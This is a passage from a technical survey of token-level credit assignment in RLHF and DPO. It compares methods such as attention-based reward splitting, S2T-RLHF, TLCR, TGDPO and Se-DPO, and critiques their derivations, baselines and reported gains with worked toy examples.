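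Chan and colleagues also offer a proof, based on potential-based shaping, that the best policy doesn't change. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the share of attention so far. The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, but the final score also depends on how the answer ends. The objective still stays the same if the rewards along the way add up to the final score, though the updates can change.

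Another problem is that attention weights are never negative. If the answer scores 2, no token gets a negative reward, even in a sentence that made the answer worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem is worse because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix the zero of the scale. A reward model that subtracts 3 from every score fits the comparisons equally well, but it gives the same answer a score of −1. The token rewards become −0.1, 0, −0.8 and −0.1, so the third token goes from having the highest reward to having the lowest.

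*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention with SHAP and LIME, two standard techniques for explaining a model's output. Both hide some of the tokens, record how the score changes, repeat this for many combinations, and fit a simple linear model that gives each token a contribution. These contributions can be negative, but the paper then applies a softmax, which makes them all positive with a sum of 1. If four tokens contributed −1, 0, 1 and 2, their shares would be 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, so a token that lowered the score still gets a small positive reward.

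The new element is a search over mixtures of SHAP, LIME, attention and the plain end reward. The team tries 25 mixtures. It trains briefly on 80 samples with each, measures the average reward on held-out prompts, and uses a statistical model to choose the next mixture. The mixing weights add up to 1, so the totals are again preserved. The shares again depend on the finished answer.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that shares for individual tokens are too fine. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal appropriate, while a token often means little alone, and dividing a noisy score among tokens may concentrate the noise on a few of them. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word at a time, making up to three variants of each sentence, and records how the score and the sentence's internal representation change. It uses these changes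 to estimate each sentence's influence, then converts the influences into shares with a formula from bargaining theory. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

On paper, these token rewards add up to the score. In the implementation, PPO never receives them. It computes one advantage $A$ for the whole answer and rescales it at each token:

$$A_t = A\Big[(1-m) + m\,\mathrm{clip}\big(w_t/\bar w\big)\Big].$$

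Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $m$ sets how much the shares affect the coefficient, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits. For an answer with an advantage of 1 and shares of 10%, 0, 80% and 10%, the coefficients are 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75 if $m$ is 0.5 and the limits are 0.5 and 2. Every token's update has the same direction, but the third token's is weighted more heavily. The equal-totals argument doesn't apply, because the method changes the size of the updates instead of the timing of the rewards.

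It is also unclear what the small network learns. Chen and colleagues train it together with the policy, on a loss of the form $-A_t \log \pi$. Taken literally, this loss falls for a good answer when the network shifts weight to tokens that already had high probability under the policy. Nothing in the loss identifies the tokens that mattered to a rater. Pretraining the network did not make training more stable, and the team concluded that the benefit comes from the limits on the weights, not from what the network can represent.

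### Results with divided scores

Chan and colleagues measured the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and policy | End only | Even split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

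In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved 86% of the gain from attention (0.66 of 0.77), even though an even split carries no information about which tokens mattered. Most of the improvement there therefore came from receiving the reward earlier rather than at the right tokens. Attention did much better than an even split only for film reviews, where the score measures positive sentiment and probably depends on a few words.

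Chan and colleagues also forced the film reviews to be longer. With a reward only at the end, training became increasingly unstable, and some runs lost a good policy. The runs that didn't fail did about as well as those with short reviews. All the methods that gave rewards along the way, including the even split, stayed stable. Chan and colleagues note that they did not search extensively for better settings, which might have stabilized the end-only runs.

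They attribute the gains to a sharp drop in the value model's loss, and Koo and colleagues report a similar drop. Part of the drop occurs because less remains to be predicted later in the answer when rewards arrive along the way. If the reward is split evenly over a long answer, the same percentage error gives a squared error about a third as large as with a single reward at the end. A lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the value model learned faster.

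Koo and colleagues reused Chan's dialogue set-up, with training data from the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They added a second set-up that trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval benchmark questions with the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. The win rates are percentages, corrected for answer length.

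| Reward | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP, fixed mixture | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME, fixed mixture | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| Searched mixtures, average of six | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| Searched mixtures, best of six | 57.6 | 64.8 |

The best searched mixture beats the end-only baseline by 9 points on HH-RLHF and by 7 on UltraFeedback. But on UltraFeedback the average of the six searched mixtures is about the same as the baseline, and the best mixture on one dataset was not the best on the other. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each win rate has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Picking the highest of six noisy numbers would produce some gain even if all six mixtures were equally good.

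Ordinary RLHF was a weak baseline on HH-RLHF. The model it produced won only 48.7% of comparisons against its own starting point, so by this measure training had not improved it. Koo and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the reward model. On the benchmark's helpfulness questions, which resemble the training data, its win rate was 56.3%, with a margin of 4 points.

Chen and colleagues trained a larger policy, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They used GPT-4o mini and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to compare its answers with those of models trained in other ways. One of those models was trained with SCAR, which divides the score among pieces of text according to their Shapley values, a measure of how much each piece adds to the score on average.

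| Opponent | GPT-4o mini: won, lost | Reward model: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, end only | 53.0, 36.5 | 51.1, 39.5 |
| Attention | 51.5, 38.0 | 48.7, 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1, 43.1 | 45.8, 44.1 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5, 35.4 | 49.5, 44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6, 41.6 | 52.2, 43.5 |

S2T-RLHF won more often than it lost in every row. In repeat tests judged by GPT-4o mini, it also beat end-only PPO with a smaller Gemma model (58.1% against 28.4%) and with Qwen3 4B (56.8% against 29.8%).

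The last two rows don't clearly support the claim that sentences are the right unit. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method beat its token-only version by 7 points and its sentence-only version by 19, which was more than its 16.5-point margin over ordinary PPO. With the reward model as the judge, the order of the two partial versions was reversed. The bargaining formula contributed little. When the team gave every sentence an equal share instead, the win rate against ordinary PPO fell only from 53.3% to 51.4%. Each training step took 81.5% longer than with ordinary PPO, mostly because of the word deletions.

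The evidence on stability is mixed too. Over three random seeds, the PPO objective changed about one-eleventh as much from step to step with S2T-RLHF as with ordinary PPO during the first thousand steps. But the spreads are much larger than the averages (0.0010 ± 0.0130 against 0.0113 ± 0.0337), and the ratio shrank to about 1.5 late in training. In one run by Chen and colleagues at more than three times their default learning rate, rewards fell below zero with the attention method and SCAR, while S2T-RLHF stayed stable. Chan and colleagues had found the attention method more stable than PPO, so its stability seems to depend heavily on the settings.

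### Rewards with a new total

Other methods don't start from a finished score. They learn token rewards directly from the comparisons, which means they also learn a new total.

*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* does this by training a model to score every token, combining the scores into one number for the answer, and fitting that number to the preference labels. The training alternates between learning the token scores and improving the language model with them. This could help with the problem from the previous section, where the right token scores changed as the policy changed. The goal stays the same if the method adds up the scores and PPO then maximises the sum, but it changes if the method averages them and PPO still maximises a sum, because the two stages then rank answers differently.

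Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model that scores each segment of an answer, and they fit the average of the segment scores to the comparisons. They consider single tokens too small to judge, since a tokenizer may split words into pieces such as "Brit" or "ce". They cut each answer where the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, because the beginning of a new phrase is usually harder to predict than its continuation. They chose the average because the preferred answers in their data seemed to be better per phrase and not just longer.

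PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, after subtracting a typical mean and dividing by a typical spread. Suppose one answer has two segments with a reward of 1 each and another has twelve with 0.6 each. The averages are 1 and 0.6, so the reward model predicts that 60% of raters will prefer the short answer. If the typical mean and spread are both 0.5, each segment of the short answer becomes worth 1 and each segment of the long answer 0.2. The totals are 2 and 2.4, so PPO favours the long answer. Adding a segment raises the total if its reward is even slightly above the mean and lowers it if the reward is slightly below, which encourages stopping early.

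Yin and colleagues estimate the mean and spread separately for different positions in the answer, which makes rewards at the beginning and the end comparable but doesn't remove this incentive. They also spread each segment's reward evenly over its tokens, because some segments run to about 20 tokens. They report gains over both end-only PPO and earlier token-level methods on three benchmarks in which language models grade answers (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench). Since the goal changed along with the timing of the rewards, we can't attribute these gains to better credit alone.

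*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reinforced Token Optimization, in which a developer trains a model with DPO, then uses its log-ratio at each token as the reward for PPO. These rewards depend only on the text so far, so the updates are sound. They add up to the DPO model's implicit reward for the answer. That implicit reward matches the ordinary reward up to a constant only if data are unlimited, and it was less accurate on finished answers in Nikulkov's tests.

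There is an odd consequence if the DPO score is the only reward. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ for the DPO model and suppose PPO uses the same $\beta$ for its penalty. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}).$$

The best policy is the DPO model itself, so perfect optimisation would only reproduce the model the developer already has. Any improvement has to come from a weaker penalty or from imperfect training, such as PPO learning from its own samples. In the tree, the DPO model writes AX 53% of the time. If PPO uses half the penalty, the best policy writes it 78% of the time, the same as with the original rewards and half the penalty.

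Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and also beat DPO. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data. The result did much to make token rewards popular, but PPO and the new method maximised different reward functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward timing. To do that, one would add up the same DPO rewards and give the total at the last token.

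The methods so far use only labels on whole answers. *TLCR* (2024), by Yoon and colleagues, also uses edits by GPT-4, which takes both answers in a pair and rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. The team labels the words GPT-4 removed as negative, the words it added as positive, and the rest as neutral. A second model learns to predict these labels from the text up to each token, and its confidence that a token is positive, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, becomes that token's reward. A token with a 75% predicted chance of being positive gets a reward of 0.5.

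These rewards have no required total, so the method changes the goal. The labels also contain far more information than one verdict per pair. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and averages over three seeds, TLCR scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 4.68 for end-only PPO, and won 77% of comparisons against it on AlpacaEval. The rewritten answers alone did not produce the gain, since ordinary PPO trained with pairs of rejected and rewritten answers scored 4.21, below PPO with the original pairs. The token labels therefore seem to have helped, but this is little evidence of whether a single verdict can be divided correctly among tokens.

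The table sorts the methods by the two conditions.

| Method | Is the total the original score? | Do rewards depend only on earlier text and the token itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Even split or attention | yes | no |
| Searched mixtures | yes | no |
| S2T-RLHF | on paper; the code rescales updates | no |
| Segments | no | partly, since the normalisation uses the final length |
| DPO scores in PPO | no, it is the DPO score | yes |
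| TLCR | no | yes |

### The whole answer as a single action

Zhong and colleagues address the mismatch between PPO's token-by-token learning and RLHF's single reward by changing the reward. *Back to Basics* (2024), by Ahmadian and colleagues, instead replaces PPO with simpler algorithms in the style of REINFORCE. As Zhong and colleagues summarise the argument, these work better because PPO is a poor fit when the reward covers the whole answer and the result of appending a token is certain.

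These algorithms treat each answer as a single action. A common version resembles GRPO but compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers only. This approach doesn't require training a value model or deciding how much credit each token deserves. Filler words in a good answer get as much credit as the rest, but they also appear in bad answers, so over many samples the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out.

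Rewards along the way may also help PPO for another reason. PPO usually combines the final score with the value model's predictions, using a setting called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, each token's coefficient is the reward still to come minus the value predicted at that point. At lower settings, the direct influence of a later reward shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ for every token in between. Chen and colleagues list $\lambda = 0.95$ among their settings, which halves the influence of the end reward about every 14 tokens and leaves only 0.6% of it 100 tokens before the end. The coefficients for the opening tokens of a long answer then depend almost entirely on the value model, which is unreliable early in training. Giving some reward near every token relieves this problem, regardless of which tokens receive it. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 or dropping the value model would relieve it too.

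Later results fit this explanation, though none tests it directly. The TLCR experiments included ReMax, a REINFORCE-style algorithm that rewards whole answers. ReMax scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, slightly above PPO's 4.68. TLCR won 67% of comparisons against ReMax and 77% against PPO, so its lead over an even 50% split was more than a third smaller against the simpler algorithm. Nikulkov, who used $\lambda = 1$, found no change in quality when he replaced PPO's trained value model with his new reward model. Whole-answer credit also remains widely used through GRPO, which Lambert lists alongside newer algorithms from 2025, such as group sequence policy optimization.

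Whole-answer credit still has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that when one number multiplies every token's update, a longer answer produces a larger update, whether or not a larger one is warranted. Updates to filler words also cancel out only over many samples, and longer answers have more tokens adding noise. These are reasons to expect slower learning on long answers.

### Baselines, seeds and length

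The gains could come from fixing PPO's value model or from stronger optimisation in general, so the quality of the baseline matters a lot. Koo and colleagues ran a 25-trial search for their mixtures but none for the end-only baseline. A search of the same size over the learning rate, the penalty and $\lambda$ might have improved the baseline as well. Chen and colleagues trained all methods with the same settings, which is fair only if those settings suit every method equally.

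Few of the comparisons repeat whole training runs. Chan and colleagues ran ten seeds on the film-review task, which used the smallest model. TLCR's averages over three seeds are the strongest evidence of this kind for larger models, although the method uses GPT-4's labels. Chen and colleagues used three seeds for their stability measures but did not report the spread across seeds in their tables of wins and losses.

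Answer length can inflate results in two ways. First, token rewards that don't have to add up to a fixed total can encourage a model to write more. In the *TLCR* experiments, removing the negative rewards made answers longer, because longer answers collected more positive tokens, and removing the positive rewards made answers shorter. Second, language models that act as judges may favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length.

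Two tests of the same method gave different results, and length correction may account for part of the difference. Chan and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the end-only one 69% of the time. Koo and colleagues ran a length-corrected test with the same kinds of models and data. Their attention-trained model won 51.4% of comparisons against the starting model, and their end-only model won 48.7%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the attention-trained model would then win only 53% of comparisons against the end-only one. Differences in training or in the judge might also have contributed to the 69% figure.

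Late in training, S2T-RLHF's divergence from the reference model was 60% higher than that of ordinary PPO. PPO with a lighter penalty on divergence would also have moved further from the reference and probably earned more reward, so part of S2T-RLHF's lead may come from its greater divergence. Chan and colleagues plotted reward against divergence and found that the attention method earned more reward at almost every level of divergence. But the reward in that plot is the reward model's own score, so the result shows only that the attention method optimised that score more efficiently. It doesn't show that people would prefer the method's answers.

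## Training experiments: weighting tokens in direct preference optimization

In PPO, a developer can change how credit is divided among tokens by changing when the reward is given. DPO has no separate reward, so the developer has to change the loss instead. With unlimited data there would be little reason to do this, because DPO already gives each token its soft advantage.

Real datasets are limited, though, and each pair supplies only one label for two sums of log-ratios. Every log-ratio counts equally, so a comma in the preferred response gets the same push as the fact that won the comparison. Since 2024, several teams have tried to help by giving token $t$ a weight $w_t$:

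$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w^+_t\,\ell^+_t - \sum_t w^-_t\,\ell^-_t\Big), \qquad \ell_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

### How the methods choose weights

SePO, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the simplest weights, 0 and 1. A small model trained with DPO on a sample of the data scores every token in the full dataset. The main model then trains only on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. Yang and colleagues also drop the reference model from the main loss and average over the selected tokens. The scoring model can be much smaller than the main model, which had up to 16.8 times as many parameters in their tests.

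T-REG, from the same year, leaves the DPO sum unchanged and adds a second loss. The language model receives two prompts, one to improve the original answer and one to make it worse. If a token of the original answer is three times as likely under the first prompt as under the second, its reward is σ(log 3) − 0.5 = 0.25, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The extra loss makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. It has more weight for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

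In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary DPO model, then use its token scores $\hat r$ to weight tokens when training a second model. A token gets a weight of $1 + \alpha\hat r$ in a preferred response and $1 - \alpha\hat r$ in a rejected one. With α = 0.5, a token that scores 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one.

The derivation of this loss splits the PPO objective into a separate problem for each token and changes the penalty weight in each. But each problem counts only that token's own reward. In the two-token tree, where the reward comes at the end, the first tokens A and B both earn 0, so the first problem leaves the choice between them at 50% instead of the correct 61%. The derivation therefore works only if the token rewards already account for later rewards, as advantages do.

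*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) computes the weights during training, which avoids the preliminary DPO run. About the first 4% of steps use ordinary DPO. After that, a network with 65 parameters sets each token's weight from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. The weights average 1 within each response. In the paper's timing test, the method lengthened training by about 7%.

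The network that sets the token weights learns from the same loss as the language model, so it can reduce the loss without improving the answers. Suppose the two tokens of a preferred response score 0.6 and 0.2, and those of the rejected one score −0.6 and −0.2. With every weight at 1, the gap between the responses' total scores is 1.6. If the network changes the weights in each response to 1.5 and 0.5, the gap grows to 2 and the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.13, although the language model has not changed.

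*TokenRatio* (ICML 2026) presents TBPO, which compares individual tokens instead of sums. At each position, up to the end of the shorter response, it compares the preferred response's token with the rejected response's token, each given the preceding text of its own response. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to the two tokens' Q-values or advantages, computed as if the reference model wrote the rest of each response.

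### Value terms that no longer cancel

In ordinary DPO, the intermediate values cancel in the sum of the token rewards. With unequal weights, they don't:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\ell_t + w_0V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(w_t - w_{t-1})\,V^*(s_t).$$

When the weight changes from one token to the next, part of an intermediate value remains. The two responses have different intermediate states, so these remaining terms don't cancel between them either.

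In the tree with β = 1, the log-ratios of the first and second tokens are 0.194 and 0.566 for AX, and −0.240 and 0 for BX. Halving the weight of the first token gives AX a score of 0.097 + 0.566 = 0.663 and BX a score of −0.120. The difference between the scores falls from 1 to 0.78, and the predicted share of raters who choose AX falls from 73% to 69%. The drop of 0.22 in the score difference is half the difference between the value after A (1.434) and the value after B (1).

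Weights can also reverse a preference. AY is worth 0 and BX is worth 1, but AY scores higher if the first token keeps its full weight and the second token's weight is below about 0.30. AY then gets credit for its good opening and little penalty for the mistake that follows.

These figures assume a fixed policy, but in training the policy adapts to fixed labels. With unlimited labels on every pair and a weight of one half on the first token, the log-ratios at that token must differ by twice as much to fit the same choices. The trained model then picks A 70% of the time instead of 61% and writes AX 62% of the time instead of 53%. A lower weight therefore moves the model further from the reference at that token, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

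Early in training, the weights work as intended because the push on each token is proportional to its weight. Most experiments probably stay in this early phase. Zhu and colleagues observe that the best settings for DPO barely reduce its loss, and that the model's answers get much worse if training continues until the loss converges. So in practice the weights act more like separate learning rates for each token than like a new model of preferences.

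Se-DPO's derivation seems to contain an inversion. Zhao and colleagues give each token its own penalty weight $\beta_t$ and want important tokens to have a small penalty, so that the model can change their probabilities more. By their own formula, a token's reward is $\beta_t$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio, so its weight in the loss should be $\beta_t/\beta$. They use $\beta/\beta_t$ instead. If training ran until it fitted the labels, the tokens with the most credit would be held closest to the reference model.

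The papers treat the leftover values differently. *TokenRatio* includes a correction for the difference in value between the two texts so far. If the preferred response already had the higher value, its next token gets less of the credit. TBPO estimates the correction either with a small added network or from the divergence between the trained model and the reference.

Zhu and colleagues' proof that the leftover can be dropped holds for a single pair with a single label, but fails when raters disagree or several pairs share tokens. They argue that the same policy maximises the predicted preference with or without the leftover, because the leftover doesn't depend on the policy and the logistic function always increases. But if 73% of raters choose AX, the best fit makes the weighted log-ratios plus the leftover differ by 1 between the two responses, with the log-ratios contributing 0.78. Without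 the leftover, the log-ratios must account for the whole difference, which is why the model ends up choosing A 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues concede that the terms don't cancel and call their loss an approximation.

Because TGDPO weights the two responses differently, it also has the side effect of changing the probability of words in an opening they share, whereas ordinary DPO's updates to those words cancel. A shared word with a positive score has a higher weight in the preferred response, so the net update makes it more likely. Training the second model thus reinforces the first model's scores for the opening.

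T-REG adds a separate loss, so the DPO term itself avoids these problems, but the added loss still pulls the policy away from the one that best fits the labels.

TBPO has a different problem because *TokenRatio* defines the chance that one response beats another as the product of its chances of winning at each position. That is the chance of winning at every position, which is a much stricter condition than being the better answer. With two positions at 73% each, the chance of winning is 53% and the chance of losing is 7%, which leaves 39% assigned to neither outcome. At 90% per position, a 400-token response would almost never win. According to the paper, TBPO does not merely copy the label to each token, and the correction does make it different, but the loss still treats the preferred response as the winner at every position.

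### When weights can correct noise

Unequal weights are most useful when there are too few labels for chance patterns to average out. Suppose that, by chance, the word "certainly" appears in six of ten preferred responses and four of ten rejected ones. Ordinary DPO will make the word more likely, and giving it a weight near zero would prevent this.

But the weighting method has to identify the word as irrelevant. A DPO model trained on the same ten pairs has learned the same coincidence, so it gives "certainly" a high score, and weights based on that score reinforce the error. T-REG's prompts draw on the language model's general knowledge of what makes an answer better, which the labels may not contain. One of its ablations fits this explanation. When T-REG used DPO's token scores in place of the prompted ones, its gain over DPO fell from 4.4 points to 1.0 on Arena-Hard but stayed at about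 5 on AlpacaEval 2.

Even sensible weights can make credit more accurate for some tokens and less accurate for others. The toy model of the tree, when trained only on labels for AX against BX, gave too much credit to the first token and too little to X. Suppose we train it again with a weight of 0.5 on the first token and 1.5 on the second.

| Token | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.5 and 1.5 | Score when every reward is known |
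|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.194 |
| B | −0.385 | −0.191 | −0.240 |
| X after A | 0.141 | 0.205 | 0.566 |
| Y after A | −0.164 | −0.258 | −1.434 |
| X after B | −0.196 | −0.345 | 0 |

The first four scores move closer to the correct values, but X after B gets even more undeserved blame. The policy doesn't improve. It writes AX 36% of the time, compared with 38% under equal weights and 53% when every reward is known.

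Zhao and colleagues argue formally that weighting tokens reduces noise. They treat each token's score as a true reward plus random error, and show that the predicted difference varies least when each token's weight is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its error. Their calculation holds the weighted sum of reward sizes constant and ignores the signs. Suppose one token is worth +1 with an error variance of 1 and another is worth −1 with an error variance of 4. The formula gives them weights of 1.6 and 0.4, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased, since a response worth 0 now scores 1.2 on average.

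### Credit that changes during training

The main argument for Se-DPO is that a fixed estimate of credit becomes outdated. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 examples and tracked its token scores on 200 other examples across 15 checkpoints. The 20% of tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped by 56% with the top 20% at the end. In a separate run with Se-DPO, the tokens with the highest early weights overlapped by only 33.6% with those with the highest final weights. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by 20%, so an early estimate predicts the final one poorly.

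In the main experiments, training with weights frozen at the end of the warm-up scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 to 2.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

Some of this drift is unavoidable because all log-ratios start at zero, so the earliest rankings are almost entirely noise. The measurements also don't apply directly to SePO and TGDPO, which take their scores from a finished DPO run. If the scores approach a stable final ranking, as the theory of DPO predicts when data are plentiful, the drift is a reason to measure credit only after training, though it doesn't show that the final ranking identifies the tokens that mattered.

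### Gains over DPO

Zhu and colleagues used nearly the same set-up as Zhao and colleagues. The model being trained generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model (ArmoRM or PairRM) picked the best and the worst. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 models, first on AlpacaEval 2 and then on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model and labeller | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
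| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7, 30.4 | 43.9, 34.3 | 47.2, 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8, 36.2 | 42.5, 40.5 | 50.6, 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6, 23.2 | 35.8, 25.4 | 34.2, 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8, 26.4 | 43.0, 30.7 | 44.4, 29.6 |

TGDPO beats DPO in every comparison, usually by 2 to 4 points, which is about the margin of error from the choice of questions alone. Lowering DPO's penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.8 to 41.7, so tuning the baseline can matter more than adding token weights.

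The published settings also make TGDPO's gains with Llama 3 8B hard to explain. In the PairRM run, the token scores are 0.01 times the logarithm of the probability ratio, and α is 0.5. A token that the first DPO model made seven times as likely therefore gets a weight of about 1.01. With weights so close to 1, TGDPO should behave like DPO with a penalty weight of 0.1. But that version of DPO scored 34.8, and TGDPO scored 43.9. Either the code computes the weights differently from the formula, or the gain has another source. TGDPO did almost as well (42.8) when it used scores from the weaker DPO model. The team calls this robustness, but the results would also be similar if the scores contributed little.

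TGDPO's more distinctive result is that it held up better than DPO under long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss converged, DPO fell to 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2, about where the model started before training, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9. A method that doesn't need early stopping would be valuable, regardless of why it works.

Se-DPO's gains with Llama 3 8B, between 5.5 and 12.2 points, are too large to be noise from the choice of questions. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 21% longer than DPO's in the ArmoRM run, but the length-corrected score still rose from 38.2 to 47.4. On MT-Bench, the same models' average grade fell from 8.2 to 6.9 with ArmoRM labels and from 8.0 to 7.4 with PairRM labels. The PairRM model averaged 9.4 or more out of 10 on writing, roleplay, science and humanities questions, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. Better style combined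 with worse accuracy would produce this pattern, but that explanation fits poorly with the gain on Arena-Hard, which includes many coding questions.

The size of the warm-up also matters a lot. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Arena-Hard scores were 22.1 with no warm-up, 28.8 with the default of 4%, 22.8 with 20%, and 25.2 with 50%. Ordinary DPO scored 23.2. This irregular pattern suggests that repeated runs with the same settings might also vary by several points.

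TBPO has the best kind of evidence because some of its tests have correct answers and need no AI judge. *TokenRatio* reports the average score on six such tests, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. The average rose from 59.3 with DPO to 61.0 with TBPO for Mistral 7B, and from 66.2 to 70.5 for Llama 3 8B. Mathematics scores rose by 4 to 5 points for both models. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, two AI judges also preferred TBPO's answers, which were shorter than those of the other methods. The reported errors account for the number of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

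### Baselines and independent tests

Compared with DPO, T-REG raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 46.0% to 51.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 35.9% to 40.3% on Arena-Hard. Gemma 2 9B's win rate fell slightly on AlpacaEval 2, from 66.9% to 66.4%, and rose on Arena-Hard, from 58.6% to 60.2%. *T-REG* illustrates its improved token credit with three example prompts and acknowledges that it does not test token credit quantitatively.

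Its tests of other teams' methods may be its most useful contribution here. After a search for good settings, SePO scored 45.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.1 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B, below DPO on both, although it was 1.5 points ahead after length correction. With Gemma 2 9B, it produced unusable text despite extensive tuning. The method that feeds DPO's token scores to PPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.7 points with Llama and 4.5 with Gemma. These tests are the closest thing to independent replications, although a team has little incentive to make rivals to its own method look good.

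The Se-DPO comparison doesn't replicate TGDPO's results. Its scores for DPO, TGDPO and the starting models all match those that Zhu and colleagues published, to the last decimal, so Zhao and colleagues apparently reused them. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own 3B and 2B models with LoRA adapters and a higher learning rate than the baselines, so the two groups of models differ in more than the weighting.

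The baselines vary between papers. Before preference training, Llama 3 8B won 25.3% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons in *T-REG*'s tests, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 30.6% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used GPT-4o. Ordinary DPO with ArmoRM labels then raised the win rate by 21 points in *T-REG*'s tests and by 10 in Zhu and colleagues'. That 11-point difference is larger than almost every gain these teams report from weighting tokens.

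## Training experiments: building regret into the objective

Token weights change how strongly DPO trains on each word, but they make no claim about what the label measures. Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO) and regret-based preference optimization (RePO) start from such a claim. They rewrite each comparison in terms of advantage or regret and derive a new loss. Return and ordinary regret predict the same choices between finished answers to one prompt, so the rewriting alone can't change the loss. The loss differs from DPO's because each derivation also adds a divergence between two policies at every token.

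### A forerunner in robot control

In 2023 Hejna and colleagues introduced contrastive preference learning (CPL) for robots. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes CPL as scoring each action in a clip by its optimal advantage. In a framework that rewards a policy for staying random, this advantage is a constant times the logarithm of the optimal policy's probability for the action. CPL can therefore learn the policy from comparisons without learning rewards, with what amounts to DPO's loss without a reference model. Robot clips often stop in the middle of a task, where return and regret differ, so the assumption that people compare clips by regret matters there. CPL also gives rejected actions a smaller weight than preferred ones, because Hejna and colleagues found that equal weights made the policy favour actions missing from the data.

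### TDPO: a divergence at every token

When Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model to write positive film reviews, it moved away from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, they wanted to control this movement token by token.

Zeng and colleagues begin with the Bellman equation, which splits each token's reward into an advantage $A_\pi$ and a change in the value $V_\pi$, for any policy $\pi$. As in the regret proof, the values cancel when two finished answers to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes a comparison of summed advantages. They call this equivalent to Knox and colleagues' regret preference model.

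The equivalence is correct, but it holds for the values of any policy, including one that writes nonsense, so it involves no assumption about how raters think. Knox and colleagues measure actions against the best policy, whereas TDPO measures them against the reference model.

Zeng and colleagues then look for the policy that, at each token, maximises the advantage over the reference model minus $\beta$ times the divergence from it. The solution satisfies

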